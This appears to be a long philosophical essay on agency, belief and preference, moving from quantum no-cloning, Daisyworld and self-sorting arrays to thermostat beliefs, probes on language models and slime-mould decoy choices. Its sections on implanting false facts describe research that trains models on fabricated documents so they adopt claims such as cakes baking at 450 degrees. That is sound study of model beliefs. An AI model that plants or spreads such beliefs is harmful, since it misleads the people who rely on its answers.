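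Copying is easy on paper or in an ordinary computer, but not in a purely quantum system, by which they mean one whose delicate quantum states nothing outside disturbs. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1 or in a combination of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Suppose a machine correctly copies 0 and 1. Quantum operations are linear, so what the machine does to a combination is the same combination of what it does to each part. It therefore produces

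α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two copies of the original would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero. So no machine can copy every quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

A purely quantum system therefore can't copy unknown states from its surroundings to build a model, or copy the model to try out its options. It could try one option, undo the calculation and try the other, but undoing it erases the first result. If the surroundings happened to contain plenty of identical copies, the system could try both. Adlam and colleagues prove that even then, no quantum operation would always perform the better action, and in general the system would perform a mixture of the two.

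The result doesn't apply to people or ordinary computers, which store information in states that can be copied. It also depends on the definition of agency, and Adlam and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only correct one. Someone who thinks self-maintenance is enough for agency could accept the proof and still look for quantum agents.

By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent because it only reacts to the present temperature by a fixed rule, and Saturn is not one because it models nothing. Block's machine also fails, because it looks up its replies instead of working out what would follow from them. People qualify even when they act without thinking, since the conditions concern what an agent can do. A woman who catches a falling cup hasn't compared her options, but she can compare them on other occasions.

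### A planet of daisies

In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. If they are right, the living Earth is a better candidate for agency than Saturn. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle (1981) objected in *Is Nature Really Motherly?* that natural selection could not have produced such regulation. Organisms evolve by competing and leaving offspring, and the Earth does neither. A microbe that used energy to improve the climate would also lose out to neighbours that enjoyed the same climate without using that energy.

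Andrew Watson and Lovelock (1983) replied in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* with an imaginary planet, Daisyworld. Its star is slowly getting brighter, and only black and white daisies grow there. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight, white ones 75% and bare ground 50%. Both kinds grow at a rate that depends on their own temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius:

growth rate = 1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − *T*)²

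The growth rate is 1 at 22.5 degrees and falls to zero at 5 and 40 degrees. To find how fast either kind spreads, we multiply its growth rate by the fraction of the ground still free and subtract a death rate of 0.3.

Black daisies are warmer than white ones because they absorb more sunlight. In a simplified version of the model, the difference is always 10 degrees, and we can then work out where things settle:

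1. If neither kind is spreading or shrinking, both must be growing at the same rate, because they share the same free ground and die equally fast.
2. Two temperatures 10 degrees apart give the same growth rate only if they are 5 degrees either side of 22.5. So the black daisies are at 27.5 degrees and the white ones at 17.5.
3. The growth rate at both temperatures is 0.918, so the fraction of free ground must be 0.3/0.918, or 33%.
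4. Daisies therefore cover 67% of the ground however bright the star is, as long as both kinds survive. Only the mix of colours changes.

| Brightness of the star | Black daisies | White daisies | Temperature with daisies | Temperature without daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.8 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

The bare planet warms by 30 degrees as the star brightens, while the planet with daisies cools by more than four. Black daisies grow better in the cold and warm the planet as they spread, and white ones take over in the heat and cool it. Watson and Lovelock thus showed that regulation is possible without foresight, sacrifice for others or competition between planets, the three things Doolittle found missing.

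Daisyworld passes Flint's test. If you dig up half the daisies, they will grow back and the temperature will return to what it was, unless the star has become so bright that they all die. But we can use the test from *Discovering Agents* to see whether the daisies' colours respond to their effect on the planet. Suppose white daisies still cool the ground beneath them but also give off a gas that warms the whole planet. In hot conditions white daisies would still grow best, so they would spread and make the planet hotter, which would favour them even more. This shows that the mix of colours responds to what suits each daisy. The original planet regulates its temperature only because a colour that cools a daisy also cools the planet.

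If a thermostat had the wrong effect, its designers would have built it differently. Daisyworld has no equivalent of those designers, because no process rejected planets whose daisies had the wrong effects. Doolittle's objection therefore still bears on agency, even though regulation turned out to be possible without selection. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2017) became more sympathetic to Gaia. He suggested that selection might act on cycles such as those of carbon and nitrogen, if selection can include some things lasting longer than others as well as leaving more offspring. That would give the Earth something closer to a designer, though a cycle that has lasted may just have been lucky.

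The real Earth is more complicated than Daisyworld. Part of its climate regulation doesn't need life. In warmer conditions, rain and rock react faster, removing more carbon dioxide from the air and cooling the planet over hundreds of thousands of years. Living things have probably also disrupted the climate. When microbes first filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, the oxygen may have helped bring on a severe ice age by destroying methane that had kept the planet warm.

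Sergio Rubin and colleagues (2020) make a stronger claim for the biosphere in *Future climates*, using the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to this principle, anything that persists in changing surroundings behaves as if it were estimating the conditions outside it and keeping a quantity called variational free energy low. This is different from the free energy that chemists use. Roughly,

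free energy = −log(probability of the inputs) + error in the estimate

where the error is a measure of how far the estimate is from the one that Bayes' rule would give. Rubin and colleagues treat the metabolism of the biosphere as its internal state and sunlight as the condition outside. Changes in the temperature of the globe, driven by the oceans, are its senses, and changes in greenhouse gases and in how much light the Earth reflects are its actions. On this reading, the biosphere infers how much sunlight there is and acts to keep the climate steady.

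The reading depends on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. If we know the state of the blanket, also knowing the state of the outside doesn't help us predict the inside. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argue that two uses of the blanket have been confused. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced blankets as a feature of statistical models, where they simplify calculations. Friston and others treat them as real boundaries between organisms and the world, but we can't infer such a boundary from a blanket in a model without further assumptions.

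Whether Saturn's outer layers count as a Markov blanket depends on the model. They do in a simple model of how Saturn cools, because heat from deep inside can reach space only through them. They don't in a model of how it moves, because the Sun's gravity pulls on every part of the planet directly. The boundary that Rubin and colleagues draw in the climate system likewise depends on which variables they chose to include. They show that we can describe the climate as if the biosphere were making inferences, but to support a claim about how the system is organised, they needed to show that it is actually organised that way.

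### Numbers that sort themselves

Computer scientists have used sorting algorithms, which put lists in order, for decades and know exactly how they work. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected abilities in three of them. They wanted a simple model of how cells reach their places during morphogenesis, the process by which an embryo takes shape. They gave each number in the list its own rule, instead of having one program move all the numbers. In their version of bubble sort, each number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.

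They also "froze" up to three of the 100 numbers, which then made no moves of their own. They defined the array's sortedness as the percentage of numbers in the right order relative to the number on their left. Sortedness sometimes fell before rising further, which they called delayed gratification. They scored it by subtracting the fall from the rise and dividing the result by the fall.

| Frozen numbers | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
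|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

The third algorithm, selection sort, showed no clear trend. From the other two, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the arrays backtrack more when they meet defects, and so are not just wandering at random. But the score also rises if each fall leads to a larger gain, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more backtracking.

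Whether the array goes backwards at all depends on how we measure its progress. Here is bubble sort putting four numbers in order:

| Array | Neighbouring pairs in the right order (of 3) | All pairs in the wrong order (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

Each swap is a step forwards if we count every pair, although the first seems to be a step backwards if we look only at neighbours. Each swap is a step forwards in any array, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and doesn't change the order of any other. Insertion sort also swaps only neighbours that are in the wrong order, so it never goes backwards by this count either. Freezing some numbers prevents certain swaps, but never causes one that puts a pair in the wrong order.

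This doesn't settle the matter, since we could say something similar about a dog that runs round a fence to reach its food. Its straight-line distance from the food increases while the distance it still has to run keeps falling. But the dog takes this route because of the fence and would run straight ahead without it, whereas a number next to a frozen one follows the same rule as before. Zhang and colleagues point out that this rule includes no check on whether a move has worked.

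The arrays don't get round the worst obstacles either, which are frozen numbers that can't move at all. Arrays using bubble sort finished with an average of 1.91 mistakes when one number was frozen and 5.37 when three were. That is close to what we should expect if no other number ever gets past a frozen one. Numbers that swap only with their neighbours can't cross an immovable number, so the stretches on either side of it are sorted separately, which usually leaves one mistake on each side.

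Zhang and colleagues use "goal" to mean only an end state that a system can often reach despite obstacles. The array has a goal in that sense. It can start in any of about 10¹⁵⁸ orders and, if nothing is frozen, it ends in the same one, even if someone shuffles it halfway through. But "delayed gratification" suggests a child who leaves one sweet uneaten to get two later, and the array represents neither a present reward nor a future one. It also fails the test that the thermostat failed. If a fault turned every leftward move into a rightward one, the numbers would keep following the same rule and never get sorted.

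In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed numbers that followed different algorithms. Numbers with the same algorithm tended to cluster, although their rules don't refer to clustering. In a mixture of bubble and selection sort, the share of neighbours with the same algorithm reached 0.69 when the array held ten copies of each value, which allowed clusters to survive the sorting. Zhang and colleagues describe the array as aiming for such a value, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that numbers with the faster algorithm reach their places first. We can test whether the array has such an aim by swapping equal numbers with different algorithms in a finished array to break up the clusters. The array would still be in order, so none of the three rules would move anything and the clusters would not form again.

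## Belief, from people to thermostats and language models

A thermostat responds to the temperature of the room without comparing its options. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", held that this response is enough for it to have beliefs. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and changes nothing in between. He gave it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on.

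McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. But he thought it had some use. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and "it believes the room is too cold" describes the same state in all of them. Such talk can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed the room was cold, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was. Neither was mistaken, because the problem was a stuck valve.

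On this account, the beliefs we ascribe to a machine should be as consistent as possible, change sensibly as information comes in, and lead to rational action given the machine's goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to explain what the machine does, which means ascribing none to a stone.

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed, to which McCarthy replied with the three beliefs. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle had argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He concluded that a theory that gives beliefs to both must be false, because it fails to distinguish minds from everything else. Most people would agree with Searle about thermostats, but he needs to explain what they lack. Philosophers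 have proposed several conditions that an internal state must meet to be a belief, and we can test the thermostat against each.

### Covarying with the world

Perhaps a state is a belief that the room is cold if it occurs when the room is cold. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals, which bends as the temperature falls because one metal shrinks more than the other. The bend changes with the temperature, as a belief about the temperature should.

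But many things that nobody would call beliefs also covary with something else. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, and Saturn's position covaries with the date. Covariation also leaves no room for mistakes. If you hold an ice cube against a thermostat's strip in a warm room, the strip bends and the heat comes on. If a state means whatever regularly produces it, the bend means "either the room is cold or something cold is touching the strip". That is true, so we can't say, as we would like to, that the thermostat has got the temperature wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

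Nor does every belief covary with its subject. People believe in ghosts, although there are no ghosts for their beliefs to covary with.

### The possibility of error

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain how beliefs can be mistaken by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to do so. Similarly, a state may have the function of indicating something, and it misrepresents the world if it occurs when that thing is absent. Such accounts are called teleological, from the Greek word for purpose.

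Dretske's example in *Misrepresentation* (1986) is a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In northern seas, the magnets line it up with the Earth's magnetic field, which points down as well as north there, so it swims away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill it. If you move it to the southern hemisphere, it swims up and dies. Its magnets may have misrepresented where the safe water was, or they may have correctly indicated magnetic north. Dretske doubted that anything about so simple a creature determines which description is right. In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan argues that the answer depends on what the bacterium does with the signal. On her account, following the signal helped the bacterium's ancestors only when it pointed to water without oxygen, so that is what the signal represents.

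The best-known objection to Millikan's account uses a case that Davidson devised for another purpose. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of Davidson, which walks home and greets his friends. The copy has no history, so on Millikan's account its states have no functions and it has no beliefs. Millikan accepts this conclusion, but many philosophers find it hard to believe because the copy could do everything Davidson could do.

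The thermostat can make mistakes by this standard. The strip's function is to indicate the room's temperature, and it fails to do so when ice touches it. But it has this function only because a manufacturer put it there. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske adds that a state is a belief only if it came to control what the creature does because of what it indicates, and did so through the creature's own learning. A rat that learns to press a lever when a light comes on meets this condition, but the thermostat doesn't, because its designers did the learning.

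### Working with other beliefs and desires

The same belief leads people who want different things to act differently. In McCarthy's simplest description of the thermostat, "too cold" always turns on the heat, so a single state both represents the room as too cold and triggers the response. But McCarthy also describes the thermostat as having one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. If the room is at 22 degrees, the heat stays off when the dial is at 20 and comes on when the dial is at 24. So the thermostat does combine two states, but only in one way.

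A woman who believes it is 22 degrees can use this belief to choose a coat, predict that the butter will soften or conclude that the forecast was wrong. She can also hold the belief without acting on it. McCarthy imagines cutting the wires between a thermostat and its furnace, so that the thermostat's metal strip still bends but its bending has no further effect. He would still say that the thermostat knows when the room is too cold, because this would help someone repair it.

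It is hard to say how many connections a belief needs, but Davidson set the number high. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. We say the dog believes the cat went up that oak. Davidson asks whether, if the oak is the oldest tree in sight, the dog also believes the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He thinks nothing can have a belief about a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water. A dog presumably has few of these, but it can still use what it has seen to decide where to run, where to wait and when to give up. If the condition comes in degrees, the dog meets it fairly well and the thermostat barely meets it.

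### Having the concept of belief

Davidson's strictest condition appears in *Thought and Talk* (1975), where he claims that a creature can't have beliefs unless it has the concept of belief. He later defended this with an example. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, empty the pocket and find none. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise.
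2. To be surprised about the coin, you must notice that what you believed was false.
3. To notice this, you need the idea of a belief as something that can be true or false.
4. Only creatures that interpret one another's speech have this idea.

If he is right, neither dogs nor thermostats have beliefs. He supports the fourth step mainly with an analogy, and the second step is doubtful too. You could react to the empty pocket because it doesn't match what you expected, without thinking about your expectation.

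Young children are a problem for Davidson. In an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children heard about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. His mother then moves it. Most three-year-olds said that Maxi would look for the chocolate in its new place, as if they didn't understand that he could be wrong. Psychologists disagree about what younger children understand in other ways. But a three-year-old who goes to the right cupboard surely believes that the chocolate is there, whatever she understands about belief.

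McCarthy agrees that the thermostat has no beliefs about its beliefs. He says it doesn't even grasp the concept "too cold", because those words belong to our language. Requiring beliefs about beliefs would distinguish the thermostat from an adult, but it would also deny beliefs to many of the people we made the concept to describe.

### Whether beliefs are things in the head

Hunter argues in *The Nature of Believing* that to believe something is to be in a position to act, think and feel in light of a possibility. On his view, there are no beliefs to find among the states inside a thing, where we have looked so far. We can count the things that Jones believes, such as that a streetcar stops at Garden Avenue and that it stops at Fern. But it makes no sense to ask how many believings she has of the claim about Garden Avenue, the way we might ask how many lungs she has. Hunter compares believing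 with owning. If Ingrid owns twenty books, we can count the books, but nobody could say whether there are also twenty ownings or only one.

This is a good argument against treating a belief as an object, but it leaves open whether something in Jones's head makes it true that she believes what she does. Being tall isn't an object either, as Hunter points out, but we can make a chair shorter by sawing off part of its legs. In the same way, a change in Jones's brain might change what she believes.

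Hunter also denies that believing something changes what a person is able or disposed to do. He thinks it only gives her different reasons for using the abilities she has. This is harder to accept, since Jones will presumably stop waiting at Garden Avenue if she stops believing that the streetcar stops there. On his account, only a rational being can act in the light of a possibility, so the thermostat isn't a believer. We would then have to ask what makes something a rational being.

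### What a probe finds in a language model

Language models are the best-studied artificial candidates for belief. A model turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. From the last layer, it calculates the probability of each possible next word. *Do AIs have beliefs?* (Vogt, 2024) reports the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's view that these models only model the statistics of human writing, so we are treating them as human when we say they believe things.

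Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Natural selection rewards reproduction, but people keep track of what is true, at least on some subjects, because that helps them reproduce. Keeping track of what is true might also help a model predict text, and we have to check whether it does.

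We can't find out whether a language model has beliefs by the methods that work on people. An economist can measure a woman's credence in rain by asking her for a number *x* and paying her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains and 1 − *x*² if it doesn't. If her credence is 0.7, she expects to earn 79 cents by saying 0.7 and only 75 by saying 0.9, so it pays her to be honest. A language model has no use for the money. But researchers can read and change every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain.

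They also need to know what they are looking for. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system isn't enough, since the thought might be that it should not kill humans. Researchers also need to know whether the system believes the thought, wants it to be true or is only supposing it. Chalmers would like them to build a "thought log" that records all of a system's important beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he also allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind. He thinks a thermostat plausibly has these, as it represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims at 70. This gives McCarthy much of what he wanted without contradicting Searle, who was talking about beliefs in the ordinary sense.

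The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a formula separate from the model. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds the results and turns the total *t* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)). If a model had only two activations and the multipliers were 2 and −1, *t* would be twice the first activation minus the second.

| Sentence | Activations | Total | Probability of "true" |
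|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Paris is in Spain | −0.5, 1 | −2 | 12% |

Real models have thousands of activations in each layer. Researchers run the model on many sentences that they know to be true or false, and a computer finds the multipliers that best separate the two groups. The probe's only input is the activations. If it also separates new true sentences from new false ones, this again shows only that the activations covary with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

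**Accuracy.** The probe's readings should be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right. Davidson similarly thought that we can't begin to interpret a foreign speaker unless we assume she is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But accuracy isn't enough. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a probe that scored over 80% on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" in them, its score fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had probably picked up something other than truth.

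**Coherence.** A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" as true should classify "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can check this even for claims whose truth they don't know, such as "The number of stars in the galaxy is even." But a representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

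**Uniformity** means that the same formula should work for sentences about cities, numbers and everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still be tracking it, so this standard is mainly for our convenience. A linear probe may also be too simple. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that models represent the average and spread of numbers they have been shown along smooth curves rather than in single straight directions.

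If a representation in a language model is to count as a belief, the model should use it as one. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, and we then change its activations so that it represents "umbrellas keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends holding a newspaper over your head instead, it was probably using that representation.

The thermostat does well on use, because bending the strip by hand turns on the heat. It is usually accurate too. But it can't be coherent in any interesting sense, because it has nothing like "not" or "and" for forming further claims.

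### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a false fact they put into a model would behave like a fact the model had learned in the ordinary way. They put 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The false facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried three methods: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing the parts of the model that seemed to store the true version, and training the model further on 40,000 documents written as though the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

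One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit rather than 350. The experimenters asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate what a bakery spends on maintenance. Prompted models and models trained on the documents used the false temperature in tasks like these, while edited models mostly didn't. It was harder to get models to adopt very implausible facts.

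The experimenters then challenged the models, either by telling them they had learned something false and should answer from common sense, or by having another model argue with them for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, but the trained ones mostly kept it and sometimes argued back. Another model, Qwen3-32B, also kept six facts after up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of critical reasoning.

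A linear probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted facts as true, in the prompted models as well as the trained ones. Yet the prompted models dropped these claims under pressure, so a probe's result isn't enough to establish a firm belief. Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter probe, using 20 false and 20 true facts that they put into a smaller model and 20 that it had learned normally. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. It detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. But a model may represent two facts differently and believe both. For example, the false documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

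The gravity case is the hardest to describe. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the experimenters asked it to find the mistakes in a text that stated the law, it marked the law as false. People can be divided in this way too. Someone may call a superstition nonsense and still avoid walking under a ladder. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the model believes the law or the person believes the superstition, although we can say exactly what each will do.

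Training can make a prompt's effect more lasting. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt each time, and then put new false facts in that part of the prompt. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

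These figures partly measure whether the model mentions the prompt rather than whether it accepts the fact. When the original model went along with a fact in the prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source, and such answers were counted as failures. The trained model also gave up its facts when challenged more often than models trained on a single fact. But there is some evidence that it accepted them, since a tool that translates activations into words produced words like "false" and "wrong" far less often for the trained model than for the original. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which also raised its scores on other tests, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

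### Changing the state and watching the answer

Other experiments change a model's activations while it is working, which tests more directly whether the model uses the information they encode. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues gave Llama and Gemma models questions with two competing answers. For instance, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is New York and then ask what the capital is. The experimenters measured how often they could decode "Paris" or "New York" from the model's activations as it reasoned. They then took activations that encoded the answer the model hadn't chosen, added them back in at intervals, and checked whether that answer became more likely relative to the other.

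| Answer strengthened | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False answer to a factual question | 85.4% | 75.5% |
| True answer to a factual question | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Implausible reading of a pronoun | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Plausible reading of a pronoun | 73.5% | 71.4% |

The percentages show how often the balance shifted in the intended direction, not how often the model changed its answer, and chance alone would give 50%. The activations affect what the model is inclined to say, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. Chalmers's warning applies here, because a representation of New York isn't yet a belief that New York is the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues partly meet this objection by showing that a false answer gained much more strength when the prompt asserted it than when the prompt only mentioned it in passing. The representation they strengthened may still be closer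 to "New York is the likely answer here" than to any view about France.

A related difficulty is that activations that represent how things stand also contain information about which word comes next. If changing them changes the output, the experimenter may have altered the prediction directly rather than a belief that led to it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses this by changing the supposed belief only in ways that leave the immediate prediction the same. These changes still had a distinctive effect on the model's later activations.

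Information can also be present in a model without controlling what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated the gap, which is the expected value the model lost by not taking the best action given that belief. Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance that the key is on the right and 20% that it is on the left, and that moving towards the key is worth 1 and moving away is worth 0. Moving right has an expected value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2, so a model that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

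Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act at once to 0.268 when it reasoned first. After reasoning, its actions fit its beliefs better, even though the probes could read its position less accurately. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Replacing part of its written reasoning with reasoning from another decision redirected its choice, but editing its activations gave much less control.

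The size of the gap depends on the values as well as the beliefs, and the values are uncertain. With four actions to choose from, the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Some apparent failures to act on a belief may therefore be errors in estimating what the model was trying to do. The wall cases don't depend on these estimates, but there are only three of them.

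Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tests whether a single degree of belief, inferred from a model's answers, predicts its responses to new prompts. This approach avoids the question of where a belief is stored. The predictions are better for more capable models. This is the sort of evidence Dennett asks for, and it also fits Hunter's view that a belief isn't an item in the head. But we can't tell from it whether a model has worked anything out, since Block's table of recorded conversations could be just as predictable.

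### Mistakes, lies and surprise

These experiments give fairly good evidence that some states in language models vary with the facts, combine with other information and affect what the models do. They don't show what the states have the function of indicating. Millikan could allow that the states have functions, because training keeps changes that improve a model's predictions, much as natural selection kept the bacterium's magnets. Language models also come closer than thermostats to meeting Dretske's requirement of learning. But a state may have helped in training because it indicated what was true or because it indicated what people write, and the two coincided in most of the training text, as magnetic north and safe water do in northern seas.

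In the false cake temperature example, whether the model is mistaken depends on the state's function. An answer of 450 degrees is a mistake if the state's function is to indicate how hot ovens should be, but the state is working properly if its function is to predict the documents the model learned from, which gave 450. A probe can't show which function the state has, because it measures the state as it is now, not why training produced it.

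Sincerity is another difference between people and machines. Vogt recounts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 imagined a machine that answers questions but can't be insincere. Because people can assert what they don't believe, Williams credited the machine with only a lesser kind of belief, which he called a B-state. A language model will write that Paris is in Spain if you ask it for a falsehood, so its output can differ from what it would otherwise say is true. Williams's machine couldn't do this, but an actor reading a script can do it without lying. To lie, a model would also have to want someone to believe the false statement.

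None of the experiments tests Davidson's condition directly. The closest is another experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked whether models can detect how strongly their own activations favour an answer. They gave each model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly its activations favoured an answer. They then asked it to label other questions, without explaining what the labels meant. The models labelled factual questions correctly 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When the researchers strengthened the false answer inside Gemma without changing the question, Gemma labelled 47% of questions 3 for that answer, up from 17%.

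So some models can respond to the strength of their own states, which a thermostat can't do. But you can tell a strong state from a weak one without having the idea that either might be false. Models also write fluently about people who have made mistakes, but this is weak evidence that they have the idea, because they learned to do so from people who already had it. A better test might start with a model that has learned to bake cakes at 450 degrees and has written the code for an oven. The experimenters could show it a batch of burnt cakes and see whether it corrects the code without being asked.

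## Preference, from people to slime moulds and language models

A program that burns a cake may have a false belief about ovens, or it may want burnt cakes. We can't tell which unless we know something about its preferences. Whether it can have any depends on whether a preference is a pattern in choices, as revealed preference theory holds, or a mental state behind those choices.

### Salmon, steak and frogs' legs

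Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2008), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend the first view. On their account, an economist who says that a woman prefers tea to coffee means only that she would choose tea if she could have either. Brain scans can't refute the claim, because it isn't about her brain. Johanna Thoma (2021), in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives a more modest reason for the same practice. People's choices may come from many different mental processes, and economists who treat preferences as patterns of choice can stay neutral about which ones produce a given choice.

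Hausman, who takes a preference to be an all-things-considered evaluation, thinks this leaves out the purpose of preferences, which is to explain choices. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016), in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics*, also hold that preferences are mental states. They compare preferences to unobservable entities in physics, such as electrons, which physicists accept as real because their best theories depend on them.

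R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered salmon or steak and chooses salmon. When the waiter remembers that there are also frogs' legs, the diner switches to steak. He doesn't like frogs' legs, but he reasons that a restaurant that serves them can probably cook a good steak.

If his preference is just what he chooses, it has reversed for no apparent reason. But if it is a state that helps cause his choice, he may have preferred a good steak to salmon and salmon to a bad steak all along, and the waiter's remark changed only his belief about the kitchen. Someone who holds the first view can reply that "steak from a kitchen that serves frogs' legs" is a different option from "steak". This is sensible here, but if we may redescribe the options after every choice, any behaviour will fit some preference, just as Saturn's path fits some utility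 function.

On the first view, a thing without a mind can have preferences if it regularly takes some of its options rather than others. A pea plant or a vending machine might qualify, but Saturn would not unless we could identify its options. On Hausman's view, none of them has preferences unless it can evaluate things. Dietrich and List's comparison with electrons is less restrictive, since we would have to find out whether the best explanation of what a plant or a program does includes a state that ranks its options.

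### A slime mould and a decoy

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no brain or nerves. It can spread over more than 900 square centimetres, and it feeds by growing towards food and sending out veins. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, asked whether it chooses according to the absolute value of each item, as most models of foraging assume.

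Experimenters gave slime moulds a choice between a dish of 3% oatmeal in the dark and a dish of 5% oatmeal under a bright light, which damages the cell. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds went to each dish equally often. The experimenters then added a third dish with 1% oatmeal in the dark. Few slime moulds chose it, since it was plainly worse than the 3% dish, but its presence changed how they divided between the other two.

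| Dishes on offer | 3% in the dark | 5% in the light |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 50% |
| Three, including 1% in the dark | 80% | About 20% |

No fixed ranking of the dishes can produce this result. Suppose 50 of 100 slime moulds rank the dark 3% dish above the bright 5% dish, and 50 rank them the other way round. A third dish can only take slime moulds away from the first two, so the 3% dish should never attract more than 50, but it attracted about 80. The argument still works if each slime mould's ranking varies at random from one trial to the next, provided the variation doesn't depend on which dishes are there.

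People, bees and birds also change their choices when someone adds a decoy like the 1% dish. In *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, Beekman and Latty (2015) asked whether this comes from the way neurons work. Since the slime mould does it too, they conclude that organisms generally compare the items in front of them instead of giving each an absolute value. They also report that the slime mould will feed in the light only if the food there is five times as concentrated as the food in the dark. This is hard to reconcile with an even split between 3% and 5%, and slime moulds may have no fixed rate for exchanging food for darkness.

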